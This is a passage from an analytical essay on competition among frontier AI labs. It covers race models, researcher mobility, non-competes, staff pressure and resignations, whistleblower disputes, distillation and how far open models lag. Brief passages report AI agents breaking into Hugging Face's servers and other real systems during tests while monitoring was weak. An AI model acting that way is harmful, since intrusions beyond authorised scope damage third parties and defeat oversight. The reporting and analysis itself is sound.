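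The sum can also keep safety know-how from spreading when spreading it would be better overall. Suppose a method for making models reliable is worth 100 as a selling point to a lab that alone has it, but only 40 to each lab if two have it. Suppose also that its spread would spare outsiders 30 in expected harm. The total value is then 110 if the researcher moves and 100 if the researcher stays. But the old lab would lose 60 from the move and the rival would gain only 40, so the old lab outbids the rival and the researcher stays.

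The theory assumes that researchers go to the highest bidder, and there is some evidence that employers, at least, bid as it predicts. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes Meta offering between $400,000 and more than $1 million in stock to engineers who had resigned, to get them to stay, with all the offers above $1 million going to people who had offers from Anthropic or OpenAI. Meta may have feared those two labs most, or the labs may simply have been offering the most money.

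But one of those engineers was so eager to leave that they would have taken less pay. In the 40-each case, the old lab can outbid the rival by up to 20. A researcher who would give up more than 20 in pay to work at the rival will leave anyway, perhaps because the rival has more chips or, in some cases, seems more careful.

### What this does to a head start

Labs that hire well can catch up sooner, which makes a head start less valuable. Suppose two rivals in Gan's model hire enough of the leader's people to cut its head start from a year to six months. The leader's chance of winning falls from 55% to 44%, and its expected payoff falls from 2.65B to about 2.32B. It would expect 2B with no head start, so the hiring removes about half of what the head start was worth.

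A lab that expects its head start to shrink has less reason to rush. If every head start shrank by half before the race ended and nothing else changed, the effect would be the same as halving the race's decisiveness. In Gan's model, that lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 49%.

The rivals have become faster, though, and near Gan's baseline each month that one lab saves adds about 0.028 to the cumulative hazard that all three labs share. The leader may also speed up when rivals get close, as the firms in Harris and Vickers's patent race do. Expecting to lose people makes a lab more patient only if the lab takes those losses into account when it sets its pace. A leader that discovers halfway through the race that its best people are leaving may hurry to use its head start before it disappears.

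These arguments all depend on know-how flowing from the leader to the labs behind it. But unlike published research, which is available to everyone, a researcher goes to one employer, which may already be ahead. In 2025 and 2026, many researchers left Google for OpenAI or Anthropic, the two labs it was trying to catch up with. Nolan reports that 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind in a year were specialists in language models or in systems that also handle images and sound, compared with 15.6% of those who joined. Moves like these probably extended the leaders' lead.

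The effect of researchers moving between labs can also change over time. When SignalFire counted the engineers going from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2025, Anthropic was much smaller than OpenAI, and the engineers probably helped it catch up. By late 2026 Anthropic was one of the leaders, so the same movement would do less to narrow the gap between labs. Meta's 2025 hiring is the clearest attempt by a trailing lab to catch up by spending heavily on recruits, but in 2026 an investor still placed Meta behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

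Hiring researchers also changes the lab they join. People in AI's count implies that nearly three quarters of Anthropic's researchers had joined within the past year, and a source told Axios that Amodei was worried about people coming for the money rather than the mission. If a lab's caution depends partly on what its staff believe, rapid hiring could make the lab less cautious even while it outcompetes its rivals for talent.

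### Non-compete clauses

A non-compete clause bars an employee from joining a rival for some time after leaving. California has refused to enforce nearly all such clauses since 1872, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered there. Employers in California can still sue people who take trade secrets, and can make leaving expensive. For example, Meta's stock grants to its 2025 recruits could take more than the usual four years to vest, so anyone who left early might forfeit some of the shares.

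In 2024 the FTC adopted a rule that would have banned most non-competes nationwide, as California already does, but a court in Texas struck it down before it took effect. The agency, by then under new leadership, voted 3–1 on 5 September 2025 to drop its appeals, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2025). The FTC estimated that the rule would have affected 30 million workers, but it would have changed little for AI researchers in California, who were already free to move.

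Researchers in London are less free to change labs. British courts will enforce a non-compete if it is no broader than the employer needs to protect its business, and many contracts add a long notice period, during which the employer can pay someone to stay at home. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that DeepMind was using non-competes of up to a year for some of its British staff. The best open-weight models are about three months behind the closed ones, so after a year at home, a researcher's training recipe may produce a model little better than those anyone can download, though the skill of developing new recipes probably lasts longer.

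Evidence on the effects of non-compete clauses comes mainly from American states that changed their laws. Michigan began to enforce the clauses in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an old statute as part of an antitrust reform. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) found that Michigan inventors then changed jobs about 8% less than inventors in states that still refused to enforce them. The effect was larger for narrow specialists, a group that would include most frontier AI researchers.

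Enforcing noncompete clauses also appears to reduce innovation. *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, 2023) compared states before and after changes in the law and found that a typical move toward stricter enforcement led to 16–19% less patenting over the next ten years. However, *The Impact of Restricting Labor Mobility on Corporate Investment and Entrepreneurship* (Jeffers, 2024) found that established firms in knowledge-intensive industries invested more when their staff could not easily leave, although fewer new firms started up.

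If these results carry over to AI, California's ban has probably made the field more inventive and led to more new labs, while established labs have invested somewhat less than they otherwise would have. More invention is normally good, but that is less clear if it mostly speeds up capability research.

None of these studies measures safety. They count patents, job changes, investment and new firms, and Li and colleagues look at financial results, so any claim that mobility makes labs more or less careful still rests on theory. Patent counts could not settle the question, because a better way to train a model and a better way to test one for deception would each count as one patent.

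## Can researchers make labs safer by leaving or threatening to leave?

Researchers can influence a lab without leaving it. A lab that is afraid of losing researchers has a reason to behave in ways they can accept. If many of the best ones care about safety, the lab risks losing them by being careless.

### What carelessness costs in pay

To use invented numbers, suppose a lab depends on 200 key researchers and is considering a cut to its safety work. Half of them don't mind, but the other half could do similar work at a more careful rival and would stay only for an extra $2 million a year each. Keeping them costs 100 × $2 million, or $200 million a year, so the cut is profitable only if it saves or earns more than that. If managers can't tell who minds and have to give everyone the raise, the cost rises to $400 million a year.

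Economists call this kind of raise a compensating differential, and it is also why night shifts tend to pay more than day shifts. The raise depends on the researchers having scarce skills and a better alternative. If 100 equally able researchers who didn't mind the safety cuts were looking for work, the lab could hire them and let the worried ones go. If every lab cut its safety work at once, the worried researchers would have no careful rival to join, so most would probably settle for a smaller raise.

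Raises totaling $200 million a year are small for a frontier lab. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about $40 billion, at an annual rate, on computing and infrastructure. If safety research took 5% of that, as Gan assumes, it would cost $2 billion a year, and cutting it by a tenth would pay for all the raises. In Gan's baseline, arriving a month sooner adds about 2.75% to a lab's expected payoff, before counting the extra danger. For a lab that expects a $1 trillion payoff, that is $27.5 billion, while the raises would cost $300 million over an 18-month takeoff.

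A threat to leave is more effective if the researchers mean it. If 100 of them left and the lab arrived a month later as a result, it would lose that $27.5 billion, or $275 million per person. The lab would therefore be willing to meet a modest safety demand, but it would also be willing to pay the researchers to stay. A researcher who accepts $50 million to stay gets richer without making the lab safer. If the money comes as shares, the researcher also gains financially if the lab moves faster.

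So the threat of leaving restrains a lab mainly when researchers want something that money can't replace. There is little evidence on how many do. More than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow automated AI development (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*), but signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a job.

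### Who is left when cautious people leave

Actually leaving can have the opposite effect from threatening to leave, because each resignation leaves fewer people to argue against a risky plan and makes the plan less expensive for the lab. Suppose managers at the same lab drop a risky plan whenever at least 40% of the key researchers object to it. With 100 objectors out of 200, they drop it. Then 50 of the objectors resign, and the lab replaces them with people who don't mind. Now only a quarter of the researchers object, so the plan goes ahead. The cost of keeping the remaining objectors has also fallen, from $200 million a year to $100 million.

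The lab may also lose safety know-how when a researcher leaves. Someone who has spent three years looking for signs that models deceive their testers knows which methods failed, and much of that knowledge is tacit. The world as a whole loses less if the person continues the same work elsewhere.

The effect of a resignation also depends on the researcher's role. Losing a specialist in training models slows a lab down, but losing a safety researcher may speed up the next release, because one fewer person is asking for more tests. A lab that thinks only about speed will therefore try hard to keep its capability researchers, and safety researchers may have the least bargaining power.

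### Influence from the inside

The best evidence that researchers have power comes from *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026). An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must prioritize safety and embrace regulation to keep top research talent. The most sought-after researchers had pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars and could criticize their employers in public.

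Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the company's researchers had openly criticized. Employees also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers. The company backed an Illinois transparency bill and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. One source close to the Trump administration complained that the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI.

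OpenAI says its policy positions follow from what it sees in its technology and how fast that technology is advancing. Curi also reports that executives were adapting to a public backlash and a run of safety incidents, and that they expected some regulation whatever they did. The researchers were probably one cause among several. The concessions were a donation and a position on a state bill, which hardly slow a lab down, so we can't tell from these cases whether researchers could get a lab to hold back a model for three months.

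Researchers sometimes put pressure on several labs at once. In February 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Google and OpenAI employees published an open letter supporting Anthropic. They argued that the government was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that another would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Joint pressure addresses the fear of losing to a fast rival, which helped drive both labs to race in the two-lab example. If the staff of every lab refuse the same work, no lab falls behind by refusing it.

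### The revolt of November 2023

The industry's most successful threat to leave may have made a lab less careful. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman was back within five days. Investors had also pressed for his return, but OpenAI could hardly have survived losing nine tenths of its staff.

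Three board members who had focused on the safety of advanced AI lost their seats, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, who was a governance researcher at OpenAI at the time (Fortune, 2024). The employees had thus strengthened the chief executive against a board whose job was to restrain him.

The board gave few details of its reasons, and its public complaint was about candor. Many of the 700 employees were loyal to Altman or angry at how the board handled the affair, and they were also about to sell shares in a deal that the crisis put at risk. Their revolt therefore wasn't necessarily a vote against safety, but it does show that staff power serves whatever most of the staff want. Safety researchers were a small minority at OpenAI, so the same threat from them alone would have been much weaker.

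### Departures and silence

Six months later, the two leaders of OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than humans, resigned. One was Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in the attempt to remove Altman. The other, Jan Leike, posted that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team could not get enough computing power, according to Techyes. Kokotajlo, who had resigned that spring and later founded the AI Futures Project, estimated in August 2024 that nearly half of the about 30 people working on long-term risks at OpenAI had left.

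Later events at OpenAI fit the sorting argument fairly well. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of advanced AI, and said communications and lobbying staff were gaining influence over what could be published. The Next Web reports that OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when the team's leader resigned, and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months. By August 2026 the company had also lost its head of safety systems, its head of ethics and a former leader of its safety teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

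A smaller safety team doesn't prove that a lab is doing less safety work, though. When the superalignment leaders left, OpenAI moved the rest of the team into its main research division, and Holmes suggested in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that this might be an improvement. A safety researcher who works beside the people training a model can change how they train it, whereas a separate team may learn about training decisions too late to change them. But a researcher inside a product team usually has a manager with a launch date to meet. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for twelve of OpenAI's frontier releases, wrote after resigning in 2026 that he and his colleagues were so busy moving from one release to the next that they had hardly any time to consider fundamental changes.

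OpenAI also made it costly for people to explain why they had left. When Kokotajlo resigned, the company required him to sign a non-disparagement agreement, promising not to criticize it, to keep shares he had already earned. According to the Chinese commentator 经叔 (2026), in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, he refused to sign but eventually kept the shares. After reporters uncovered the terms in May 2024, OpenAI released former employees from them.

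Such terms weaken the pay mechanism because researchers can demand more money from a careless lab only if they know it is careless, and the people who know best have just left. In the example, if only 20 of the 100 worried researchers found out about the safety cut, keeping all 100 would cost the lab $40 million a year instead of $200 million.

### Resigning in public

Some people who leave say little even when free to talk. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in early 2026 with a letter warning of a world "in peril". Landymore found the letter "painfully devoid of specifics". Sharma explained in *Why I Left Anthropic* that he had only wanted to say goodbye honestly and hadn't expected so many people to read the letter.

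Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining at OpenAI, moved to Anthropic in May 2026 and resigned in September. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff understood them well but were racing anyway because they believed no rival would be as careful. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

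Anthropic can't have lost much labor when Coxon resigned, since he had been there for four months. The resignation had its effect through how his colleagues responded. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, publicly agreed with him, putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that the most senior employees were the most worried. Both kept their jobs. According to the sorting argument, a resignation leaves fewer people at a lab who will speak up, but Coxon's gave these two an occasion to do so.

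*Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) credits Coxon's resignation with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate together behind one bill. Public attention to AI risk rose sharply in the following days, but *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that the heads of AI companies were calling for a slowdown at the same time. Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had also broken into real computer systems that summer. It's hard to tell how much of the attention was due to Coxon, and even harder to tell whether either lab slowed down because of him.

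### The firings of October 2026

One of those break-ins led to the most bitter dispute so far between a lab and its safety staff. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Months earlier, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This account comes from a letter by twenty House Democrats, which cites the New York Times and is the subject of *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026). If it is accurate, employees correctly identified the problem and raised it internally, but executives put the release schedule first.

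OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate the break-in. About a month after METR published its report, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, two of whom had worked on the investigation. The table gives their accounts, mostly from *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

| Person | Work at OpenAI | Account of the firing |
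|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Technical contact for METR | OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR, which he says was his job |
| Mikita Balesni | The investigation, and commitments among labs to keep AI systems open to monitoring | He believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests |
| Jasmine Wang | Program manager | OpenAI told her that she had opened an executive's email; she says the company gave her access for recruiting and didn't remove it when she asked |

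OpenAI says "a thorough investigation" found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, as CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI has not made its specific reasons public. According to Constantin, the company reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. All three researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI.

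Outsiders can't settle this, and both sides may be partly right, because a message to an outside researcher can break a company's rules and still be useful for safety. OpenAI had fired safety staff amid dispute before. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reports that it dismissed the two in 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Early in 2026 it fired a safety executive who had opposed the release of AI erotica. KFGO reports that the company accused her of discriminating against a male coworker, an accusation she called "absolutely false".

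What people still at OpenAI believe about the firings may affect their incentives more than what actually happened. The three wrote that their colleagues had become "afraid to speak". Curi's account of researchers' extraordinary influence, published the day after news of the firings broke, mentions them as a sign that this influence has limits. The firings are compatible with such influence if it belongs to researchers whom a lab can't easily replace. OpenAI might have been slower to fire the leader of its next training run.

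### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, and much of what worries safety researchers is legal. California partly closed this gap with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. The act bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. It protects those who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The largest developers must also give staff an anonymous way to report such dangers internally.

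The act covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company who can address them. It doesn't mention journalists or nonprofit groups. The October dispute concerns contact with METR and with a researcher at Redwood Research, both private organizations, so the act might not help the three even if everything they say is true. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley proposed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would give AI workers nationwide a right to report dangers.

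House Democrats asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to promise that the company would not fire people for sharing safety information. A chief executive can drop such a promise when it becomes inconvenient, so a researcher deciding whether to speak up would be wise to give more weight to the law and to how easily they could find another job.

### Leaving to check the labs from outside

Some safety researchers leave for organizations that evaluate labs. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 and planned to join METR. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's policy research, didn't think companies should evaluate themselves, so he founded AVERI, which works on independent audits.

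Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, gives a reason for leaving that is consistent with the economic analysis. Competition pushes every lab to underinvest in safety, and he doubts that politicians will restrain the labs while nobody outside can see what they are doing at the frontier. An evaluator who publishes a lab's failures lets customers and regulators react to them. The lab then bears some of the burden of risks it would otherwise have left to others, which shrinks the hazard externality. An evaluator can also bring its safety know-how to several labs.

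Evaluators can examine only what labs let them see. The three researchers OpenAI fired feared the company would use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or limiting METR's access. Even an evaluator who used to work at the lab and knows which questions to ask needs someone there who is willing to answer them.

### Should cautious people join a careful lab?

A related argument concerns joining a lab rather than leaving one. Shaya Zarkesh worked at Anthropic for almost two years and was leading a team that built research infrastructure by the end. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) argues that Anthropic has sped up the race by pushing the frontier forward itself, helping Chinese developers who distill its models, and putting pressure on OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves itself.

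Zarkesh also argues that Anthropic's staff have a motive to keep thinking badly of rivals, because the better those rivals behave, the weaker Anthropic's case for staying ahead of them. He says he saw the full extent of this in himself only after he left. Jeff Wu, who worked at both companies, similarly told New York Magazine that Anthropic needed a story in which its competitors were evil. Labs that think this way will also find it harder to agree on a slowdown.

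The reply is that a careful lab at the frontier sets standards that others follow, and that nobody listens to a lab that has fallen behind. Zarkesh partly agrees. He credits Anthropic with setting important precedents for safety and transparency, publishing valuable research and, more recently, making real sacrifices, such as delaying its next big training run and moving many capability researchers to safety work. Amodei claims that rivals take an interest in a responsible practice once they hear that they have lost recruits because another lab had adopted it. If true, this would be an example of the pay mechanism.

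Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much influence a careful lab would need. Suppose a group of recruits helps Anthropic finish takeoff a month sooner. In the baseline, this adds about 0.028 to a cumulative hazard of 1.39, which raises the probability of catastrophe from 75% to nearly 76%. To offset this, the standards Anthropic sets would have to cut the total hazard across all labs by about 2%, which doesn't seem impossible. If the recruits came from a rival and their leaving slowed it down by the same amount, the two effects would cancel, and any influence at all would be a gain. Because the labs in Gan's model are identical, this calculation leaves out the reason many people give for joining, which is that it matters who gets there first.

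It is harder to estimate how much a careful lab influences the others. Competition can weaken the careful lab's own standards, and Zarkesh points out that Anthropic gave up a commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions. He also doubts that a good example will spread far among labs that don't trust or talk to each other, an argument that EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) highlights. But he doesn't ask his former colleagues to resign. He thinks Anthropic is in an extraordinary position to do good, and he wants the people still there to question the beliefs that put it in that position.

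## How fast does know-how spread between labs, and does that make them more careful?

One of Zarkesh's complaints about Anthropic is that Chinese developers learn from its models by distilling them, which doesn't require anyone to change employers. Know-how also spreads through papers, products and theft, reaching labs that could never have hired the people who produced it. Whether this makes the labs more careful depends partly on how fast the know-how spreads.

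### How know-how gets out

The simplest way for know-how to spread is through published papers, which is how OpenAI got the transformer from Google. Releasing a model's weights gives other labs something more directly useful. DeepSeek built smaller versions of its R1 model on Meta's Llama, whose weights anyone could download. When R1 came out, Meta reportedly set up "war rooms" of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had built it, according to Arbel and Tokson.

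With open weights, a rival can run and adapt a model but can't easily repeat the work that produced it. Lambert reserves "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases, and none included the full data recipe.

Sometimes a rival learns a lot just by seeing that something works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which does much more computing before it answers than earlier models did. Researchers had long suspected that this approach would pay off, but nobody had shown that it worked at scale. OpenAI kept quiet about its methods, yet four months later DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach. Arbel and Tokson think o1 gave competitors a goal they knew was achievable. DeepSeek may have been close already, so we can't say how many months o1's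 release saved it.

Theft is the hardest route to measure, because victims may not notice or report it. Arbel and Tokson cite at least one known breach in which an intruder took proprietary data from a major AI company, and they doubt that American labs could keep out government-backed hackers. Stolen training code and records of failed experiments could give a thief a head start on the next model, whereas stolen weights provide only one finished model.

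### Distillation and the accusations of 2026

One sign of distillation is that DeepSeek's V3 has repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT, which suggests that its training data included ChatGPT's answers, though these could have come from the web, where they are common. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax ran distillation campaigns involving more than 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

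In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Reuters (2026) reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* that Chinese officials had defended distillation in talks that July as a standard technique. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

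An American official told Reuters that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have an interest in the answer they gave.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 did significantly worse on hacking tests than the best recent models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. That would make sense if the American models refuse most requests to write attacks, leaving few answers to copy. But Moonshot may instead have put less work into hacking skills.

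### How far behind are the followers?

Several groups have estimated how many months it takes other developers to match the best public models. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index. Mozilla compares the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, eight of which have private questions. CAISI (2026) ran its own tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

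| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight models with the frontier | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The same, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open with closed models, by length of task | About 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open with closed models, on public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
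| *How far behind are open models?* | Open with closed models, on private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese with American models, since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with the frontier | About 8 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro with the first closed model to match it | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, by the same method | 177 days |

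Private benchmarks probably give a better idea than public ones of how far behind open models are in ordinary use, because developers can train on public questions or on material very like them.

The measured lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and its lag has grown by a day every day since. By Raschka's count, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Ergo 175. A gap of several months can also look small when expressed as a difference in scores. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart.

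Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that chip controls and the crackdown on distillation could widen Chinese models' lag to up to nine months.

These figures roughly measure how long a publicly released capability stays exclusive, which a leader wants to know when deciding how hard to compete. Unreleased capabilities stay exclusive for longer. None of the figures measures the spread of know-how itself, since a follower may have discovered the same thing independently or bought more chips.

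### Labs publish less than they did

Leading labs now tell their rivals less. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size, its training data and its training method, and gave competition as well as safety as the reason. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back strategic papers on generative AI for six months. The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a scorecard by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, gave developers an average of about 40 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. (The criteria and the list of companies had changed, so some of the drop may not be real.)

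The trend in open weights is less clear. Meta did more than any other American company to popularize them, but Epoch AI lists Meta's April 2026 model, Muse Spark, as available only through the company's own service. According to Mozilla, a major American lab had returned to open weights by September. In October, Lambert listed Muse among the open-weight families.

Economic theory predicts that firms will keep some ideas secret. *Innovation and Strategic Network Formation* (Dasaratha, 2020) models firms that create technologies by combining several ideas, some of them learned from each other. A firm that lets its engineers mix with other firms' engineers learns more but also gives more away, and a technology earns nothing once a rival knows all the ideas in it. In equilibrium, firms are just open enough to reach the threshold between ideas staying within small, isolated clusters of firms and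 ideas spreading widely through the industry. All the firms would earn much more if they were all slightly more open, but no firm gains by opening up alone.

AI labs have even less reason to be open than the firms in this model, which can't learn without exposing their own know-how. A lab can read every paper its rivals publish while publishing nothing. So if the spread of know-how makes labs more careful, we can't count on them to share it.

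### If labs published every finding at once

Gan considers the extreme case in which every lab immediately publishes everything it learns about making models more capable, so all labs work from one shared frontier. He calls this open source, although Lambert uses the term differently.

When findings are private, a lab whose extra research saves it a month keeps the whole benefit of arriving sooner but takes into account only a third of the added danger. If the lab publishes that research instead, its work becomes a third of a common effort and brings all three labs forward by about a third of a month.

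The lab gains r/3 from discounting for that third of a month. Its chance of winning stays at one third, because its rivals arrive at the same time. The shared hazard rises by V/3, where V is the value of a month. The lab stops speeding up when V/3 = r/3, or V = r. This is the same hurdle as under the common rule, 0.25% a month. In Gan's baseline, the labs would then slow to the common rule's pace, and the probability of catastrophe would be 6%.

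Publication removes the hazard externality as well as the contest. Making early arrival worthless removes only the contest, and leaves the hurdle at 0.75% and the risk at 12%, because a lab still gets all of the time it saves but counts only a third of the danger. Publication cuts the lab's gain in time to a third too, so the lab weighs danger against time as the common rule does.

The result determines only the average amount of research. One lab could do all of it while the others do none, and Gan assumes that contributing has no direct cost. A real lab that pays for discoveries its rivals get for free would probably cut its research for ordinary commercial reasons, which would also slow the race. More important, the result holds only if labs think delay makes them safer. If they see little danger, they have little reason to slow down, and sharing everything just saves them from repeating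 each other's experiments.

Gan gives three reasons why real publication falls short of this ideal. One is delay, because a lab that publishes late keeps its head start for that long. If rivals learn everything three months late, no lab can get more than three months ahead. In the baseline, a three-month lead over two level rivals is worth about 0.16B, compared with 0.65B for a year's lead. But the first month of a lead is worth as much as before, so level labs would still have the same reason to try to get one month ahead. Publishing after a fixed delay may therefore slow them much less than the lost value of long leads suggests.

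The next problem is that when a lab keeps its research private, it again has a private reason to hurry. The last is that published research also reaches foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. If American labs shared their findings only among themselves, they would have to keep them from everyone else, and the number of fraudulent accounts Anthropic found suggests that would be difficult.

### If half of a lead leaks away

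Real leaks fall between complete secrecy and complete publication. For example, if half of any head start leaks away before the race ends, the race becomes half as decisive, as it does with the hiring of researchers. The contest's part of the racing hurdle drops from 7.5% to 3.75% a month, and the whole hurdle from about 8.3% to 4.5%. Gan's table for a race half as decisive gives a research share of 8%, a takeoff of 29 months and a 49% risk of catastrophe.

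Gan did not calculate these figures for leaks, and nobody has measured what fraction of a lead leaks. The figures also don't account for a leak making the rivals' models more capable sooner, in addition to shortening the leader's lead. If all three labs were building on each other's findings, 8% research would get them through takeoff in less than 29 months, with more danger.

But a lab that foresees this has a further reason to slow down. Suppose its research saves it a month and the leak saves each of its two rivals half a month. The three labs save two months in total, so the hazard rises by 2V/3 rather than V/3. The lab gains 0.25% from discounting and 1.25% from the contest, or 1.5% in total. Setting 2V/3 equal to 1.5% gives a hurdle of 2.25% a month. In the baseline, a hurdle of 2.75% corresponds to a risk of 33%, so the risk here would be somewhat lower.

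However, a lab worried about making its rivals more dangerous can keep better secrets instead of slowing down. The model assumes that labs can't choose how much know-how leaks, but in practice they can secure their computers and stop publishing.

### What a leader does with its lead

The philosopher Nick Bostrom was more pessimistic about openness in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He accepted that sharing speeds up progress and spreads its benefits, and he thought openness about safety methods was probably good. But he worried that sharing source code and scientific findings could leave several developers close together around the time that advanced AI arrives. A developer might then lose the race by using a safety method that causes any delay or makes its system perform a little worse.

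Suppose, as a made-up example, that the leader's model needs six months of extra safety work. A leader that is a year ahead can do this and still finish first, but if leaks have cut its lead to three months, a rival will pass it halfway through the work.

Gan and Bostrom consider different stages of the race. In Gan's model, leaks help because they reduce the reward for getting ahead. Each lab sets its pace only once, so no lab can get ahead and then slow down to be careful. Bostrom starts with a lab that already has a lead and asks whether the lead is large enough for it to do that.

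We can use Gan's formulas to see when Bostrom's point matters most. In the baseline, waiting a month lowers expected payoff by about 2.8% for a lab level with its rivals and about 2.4% for a lab with a one-year lead, before counting any reduction in danger. So a long lead only slightly reduces what a lab loses by being cautious. If the race were far more decisive, with each month of head start multiplying a lab's odds by 1.65 instead of 1.08, a month's wait would lower expected payoff by about 17% for the level lab and less than 0.5% for the leader. In a race like that, a leak that brings rivals level with a careful leader could do real damage.

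A lead also improves safety only if the leading lab uses it for that purpose. Anthropic did so when it decided to delay a big training run, but a leader can just as well use its lead to release more products.

Leaks may have the opposite effect on labs that are behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, lagging players took more risks, and players responded to what their opponents had done in the previous round. A lab that can catch up by copying may therefore feel less need to take risks, and the leader would then have less risk-taking to respond to. This extrapolates from a simple game. In Harris and Vickers's patent race model, by contrast, a narrower gap makes both firms try harder.

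### More labs near the front

Leaked know-how also lets more labs compete. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American labs with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese ones. Many of the Chinese labs could not have come so close to the American ones if each had needed to discover everything itself.

In Gan's model, adding a lab gives each lab one more rival to take the prize from and leads each to take into account a smaller share of the danger. The racing hurdle is 5.0% a month with two labs, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four, and the risk of catastrophe is 53%, 75% and 81% respectively.

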